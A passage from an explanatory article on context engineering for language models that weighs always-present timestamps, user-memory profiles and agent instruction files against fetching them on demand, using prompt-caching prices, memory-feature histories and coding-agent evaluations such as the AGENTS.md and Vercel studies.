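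Jeong also suspected that a line such as "It is currently 2:47 AM" makes a model curter or more likely to express concern for the user. Law's test can't settle this, because a letter-counting task gives a model little reason to express concern. One Gemini user who works at night reported that it repeatedly told them to go to sleep, so giving a model the right time evidently doesn't prevent such advice.

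If a precise time does have this effect, Jeong suggests giving the model only a coarse time of day, like "morning" or "evening". This would remove some risks, such as the model confusing the minutes on a clock with a number in an arithmetic problem. But it would do little to prevent bedtime advice, because "night" still suggests that the user should be asleep. A product could merge evening and night into one period, but then the model couldn't tell whether a restaurant that closes at ten is still open. Coarse time works better for greetings and email drafts than for questions about opening hours.

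Jeong's other two suggestions let the user choose. One is a setting that turns the clock off, and the other is a command, "/now", that adds the exact time and time zone to a single message. A user who types the command has decided that the time matters, so an unneeded mention is unlikely. But the command doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed that the answer depends on the time.

### Why a timestamp near the top is expensive

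Prompt caching gives developers another reason to be careful with timestamps. A chatbot's instructions and tool descriptions may be thousands of tokens long, and the product sends them again with every message. Because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, the provider can store the keys and values from one request and reuse them for whatever opening text a later request shares with it.

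If one token near the top changes, the tokens after it take in different information through attention, so their keys and values change too and the provider has to recompute them all. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a request can use the cache only if the text is identical up to the end of the stored part.

Suppose a product has 20,000 tokens of fixed instructions and tool descriptions and uses Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Writing to the cache costs $10 per million for the default lifetime of five minutes, which starts again each time a request uses the stored text. If requests arrive less than five minutes apart, the fixed text costs this much:

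| Position of a timestamp that changes every time | First request | Each later request | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top, with caching | $0.20 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Near the top, without caching | $0.16 | $0.16 | $16.00 |
| After the fixed text, with caching | $0.20 | $0.004 | $0.60 |

The timestamp is perhaps a dozen tokens and costs about a hundredth of a cent. Nearly all the extra expense comes from the 20,000 tokens after it. In a long conversation the extra expense is even larger, because the earlier messages also come after the timestamp.

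Moving the timestamp down isn't always enough. Developers mark the end of the text they want the provider to store, and Anthropic warns against putting this mark on a block that contains a timestamp, because the developer then pays to store a new copy with every request and never reuses one. The automatic setting causes the same problem when the last block changes with each request, so the developer has to place the mark by hand at the end of the fixed text.

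Claude Code's developers have made a similar error. Xu's *AI Reading* reproduces an article by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who lists a detailed timestamp in the system prompt among the things that have broken the program's cache. Claude Code now leaves the system prompt unchanged and puts updates, such as a new date, in the next user message or tool result, inside a tag that labels them as a system reminder.

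The user's turn is the cheapest place for a timestamp, but it may be one of the worst for unneeded mentions, because the timestamp can look like something the user typed, just as the long-conversation reminder can. A system message in the middle of the conversation avoids this and still leaves the cached text intact. A date or a coarse time of day can stay earlier in the prompt at little cost, because it changes at most a few times a day.

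A clock tool keeps the fixed text unchanged, since its description is always the same, but the model has to run twice whenever it calls the tool. With the prices above, reading the 20,000 tokens again costs $0.004, and writing a call of 50 tokens at Fable's output price of $40 per million costs $0.002. The total of $0.006 is about 60 times the cost of a timestamp placed after the fixed text. The clock is therefore cheaper only if fewer than about one message in 60 needs the time, so the reason to use one has to be that it improves the answers.

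### Searching old chats or loading a profile

With memory, there is much more information to leave out. Claude's first memory feature, released in 2025, had the opposite design to ChatGPT's. Willison's *Claude Memory* described it in September of that year, drawing on work by Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers such systems. Each conversation began with no information from earlier ones. Claude had one tool to search past chats for a topic and another to list recent chats, optionally from a period such as last week. Willison confirmed this by asking Claude to list its tools.

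ChatGPT instead loaded a profile of the user into every conversation. In his talk *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, Khemani (2026) described his own profile, which he had got ChatGPT to reveal. It had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens of dense notes, and ChatGPT seemed to update it every few days. It recorded overlapping trips to Thailand and Turkey in 2025. Khemani had discussed the two countries as alternatives and gone to Thailand, but he had never been to Turkey.

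A search of the original chats could have found the discussion, including the words that showed he was still deciding. The search would also have run only when a question seemed to call for it. The profile put the false claim about the trip in the context of every conversation, including those about spreadsheets.

Searching also lets the user see when Claude looks at old chats and what it looks for, which Willison liked. In the original design, if an answer seemed oddly personal and Claude had made no search, old chats could not have been the cause. Users can't make the same check with a preloaded profile, because it is present whether or not it affects the answer.

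Search has the same weakness Jeong saw in clocks, which is that the user or the model has to think of using it. If a vegetarian asks, "What should I cook tonight?", nothing in the question shows that an earlier chat contains something useful. In the 2025 article that Willison quoted, Khemani wrote that Claude used its memory only when the user explicitly invoked it. In his later talk, he said the model decided for itself. A short profile containing the word "vegetarian" solves this problem as long as the model can leave the word out of an answer about web security, but several models could not do this with Wang and colleagues' profiles.

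Both companies now combine the two approaches. On 11 September 2025, the day Khemani published his description of Claude's design, Anthropic announced memory summaries for Team accounts. It gradually extended them to other plans, reaching free users in March 2026. Khemani says Claude's summary is about 1,000 tokens of full sentences and is updated daily. ChatGPT gained a tool for searching past chats. In June 2026 it also began to show users a description of their profile, though Khemani says this is a summary of the profile and not the text the model reads. He studied the products from outside, so the sizes and schedules may have changed.

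Claude has since partly returned to its earlier approach. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries, sorted into categories, that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Since late August, users have been able to edit or delete each entry, and subjects such as health and beliefs stay out of memory unless the user chooses to include them. Separate entries would let the model read only what it needs, but it is unclear from Anthropic's notes whether it does this or receives them all at the start. Excluding health by default helps either way, because a model can't offer unrequested sympathy about an illness that was never stored.

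Price matters more for a user profile than for a timestamp. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 4,000-token profile would cost 4 cents to write to the cache at the start of a conversation and less than a tenth of a cent to read again with each later message. Because the profile differs for each user, it should come after the instructions that all users share.

### Coding agents with less to read

Coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and tests software over many steps, have long relied on instructions that are always in the model's context. In July 2026, however, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Shihipar reports in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the cut caused no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

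Some of the text removed from the prompt was needed only occasionally, such as detailed instructions for reviewing code and checking that it works. Anthropic moved this material into skills, which are packages of instructions that the agent can load when a task calls for them. It made a similar change to certain tools, so the agent now has to search for their full descriptions before using them.

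Other text was too rigid. Under an old rule, Claude was to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. This suited most tasks but not complicated code that needed explaining, and it could contradict the user's wishes. Under the new prompt, Claude is to match the style of the surrounding code. Shihipar says Claude could usually work out what the user wanted despite conflicting instructions, but had to think harder to do so.

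Anthropic dropped rules, examples and repetitions at the same time as it moved material into skills, so its result can't show how much loading on request contributed. Shihipar also gives no scores. The result does show that most of the old prompt was unnecessary for these models on these evaluations. Shihipar says older models needed some of the rules, so a prompt that was once useful can become a burden when the model improves.

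Developers add their own instructions in a file that the agent receives whenever it starts work. The file is named AGENTS.md for many agents and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help by running four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a file.

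Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. All three changes could easily be due to chance. The increase in costs was clearer, at 20% to 23% with model-written files and up to 19% with developers' files.

When given the files, the agents ran more tests, searched more of the project and used the tools that the files named. Agents used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise, though the projects that mention uv are presumably also the ones that use it. Project overviews, which the companies behind the agents recommend, did not help agents find the right files any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini used steps to look for the instruction file and reread it, although the text was already in its context.

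In these experiments, text supplied with every task caused harm mainly because the agents followed it. An instruction to run the full set of tests adds time to every task, even when a single test would be enough. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project.

### When fetching fails

Gloaguen and colleagues compared a file with no file, which leaves open whether agents would do better by fetching the same material. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested all three conditions on real tasks from three Python projects, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, ran a similar comparison on features so new that models had not learned about them in training. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the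 material to fetch was a skill containing the Next.js documentation. These are the shares of tasks that passed:

| Test | No added material | Always present | Fetched by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri, Claude Code | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Khatri, Codex | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Vercel | 53% | 100% | 53%, or 79% if told to fetch |

Khatri found no clear difference, but the test had only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Khatri estimates that a test this size would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. In two of the three projects, the material to fetch was also 10 to 18 times longer than the always-present file. Khatri's reading of near misses is more informative. Khatri found that the agents failed because of mistakes in design or logic, which no general guide to the project would have prevented.

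Claude Code did run the full set of tests less often in one project whose file included a warning that they take over 20 minutes. It ran them 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times when the file was always present, and 1.7 times when it could fetch the file. This comes from a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed it only afterward, but it suggests that the agent read the file when it had to fetch it.

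In Vercel's test, the agent never opened the skill containing the documentation in 56% of cases, and the pass rate was the same as with no documentation. Telling the agent to use the skill raised its use to over 95% of cases and the pass rate to 79%. With an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, the agent passed every task.

Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but all its pass rates fit a set of 19. If there were 19, the rise from 79% to 100% is only four tasks and could be luck, while the rise from 53% to 100% is nine and probably isn't. The winning design also didn't supply all the documentation every time. Its AGENTS.md file contained an index of the documentation, compressed to 8 kilobytes, and an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered. The agent still had to open the documentation files, so the text that was always present served mainly as a reminder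 that the information existed.

This helps explain why the studies disagree. Vercel's agents lacked the facts they needed, but they had learned an older way of doing the same thing, and a model is unlikely to look something up when it already has an answer. The Python projects that Gloaguen and colleagues used posed less of a problem, since models are well trained in Python and can get most of the other information they need by reading the code.

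Software can also decide when to load information, so that the model doesn't have to. *Prompt caching*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes instruction files in subfolders and rules tied to particular file paths, which load only on demand. This works well in programming, where a file's location is a good sign of which instructions apply. A question about dinner doesn't come with a file path that software could use to tell that the user's diet is relevant.

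### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on how often the information matters and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $r$ be the share of questions where the information matters and $m$ the chance that the model then fails to call the tool. Let $u$ be the chance that a model with the information in its context mentions it when it doesn't matter. If a missed call costs $C_m$ and an unneeded mention costs $C_u$, the average cost per question is

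$$\text{always-on}=(1-r)\,u\,C_u\qquad\text{on-demand}=r\,m\,C_m$$

The on-demand tool is better when

$$r<\frac{u\,C_u}{u\,C_u+m\,C_m}$$

The numbers below are invented. Harm is measured in units of one mildly annoying remark, and the last two columns give the total harm for 1,000 questions.

| Case | $r$ | $m$ | $u$ | $C_m$ | $C_u$ | Always-on | On-demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 5% | 30% | 2% | 10 | 1 | **19** | 150 |
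| Time of day, with a model that rarely forgets the clock | 5% | 1% | 2% | 10 | 1 | 19 | **5** |
| Facts about health and family | 2% | 20% | 20% | 5 | 5 | 980 | **20** |
| Documentation for a new version of a framework | 80% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1 | **10** | 4,000 |

In the first case, the time matters in 50 of the 1,000 questions. The model fails to check the clock in 15 of these, and each failure counts as much as 10 unneeded remarks. A timestamp would lead to only 19 unneeded remarks in total. The clock would be the better choice only if the time mattered in fewer than 0.7% of questions. With a model that fails to check the clock 1% of the time when it is needed, that threshold rises to 17%, so better tool use alone can reverse the decision.

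Health facts are better supplied through the tool because they seldom matter and are painful to read in the wrong place. The documentation is better included every time because the agent needs it most of the time and often fails to fetch it. A short index lowers $m$ without putting everything in the context, and a relevance clause in the system prompt can lower $u$.

Real values are hard to find. Vercel's 56% measures $m$, but only for one skill and a set of tasks chosen to need it. The always-on side should also include the information's influence on answers that don't mention it, which is harder to count than mentions. The rule also assumes that a model uses injected information whenever it matters, but the models that kept giving the old names of Vietnamese wards did not.

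### After the model has fetched something

The rule also slightly overstates the benefit of tools, because a fetched result becomes part of the context like any other text, and the model can then overuse it. When Vercel told the agent that it must open the skill, the agent read the documentation first and relied too heavily on its patterns. In one task it wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration file. When it was told to explore the project first and then open the skill, it made both changes.

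The result also normally stays in the conversation for later questions. Suppose each conversation has ten questions, and the facts about health and family are needed at random. Because of earlier calls, about 7% of the questions where the facts don't matter would still have them in the context. If the model mentions them as readily as before, the on-demand penalty rises from 20 to nearly 90. This is still far below 980, but most of it now comes from unneeded mentions.

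A fetched time can also go out of date. If a user asks at 2:47 a.m. whether a pharmacy is open, then returns to the same chat after breakfast, the model still has only the 2:47 reading. Unless it calls the clock again, it may rely on that reading and wrongly tell the user to go to bed.

A product could delete the result once the model has used it, but this changes the conversation from that point on, so the provider has to process everything after it again. If 10,000 tokens follow the deleted result, writing them to the cache at Fable 5.2's price would cost 10 cents, while reading them from the cache without the deletion would cost a fifth of a cent. Deleting the result straight after the answer is cheaper because less text follows it.
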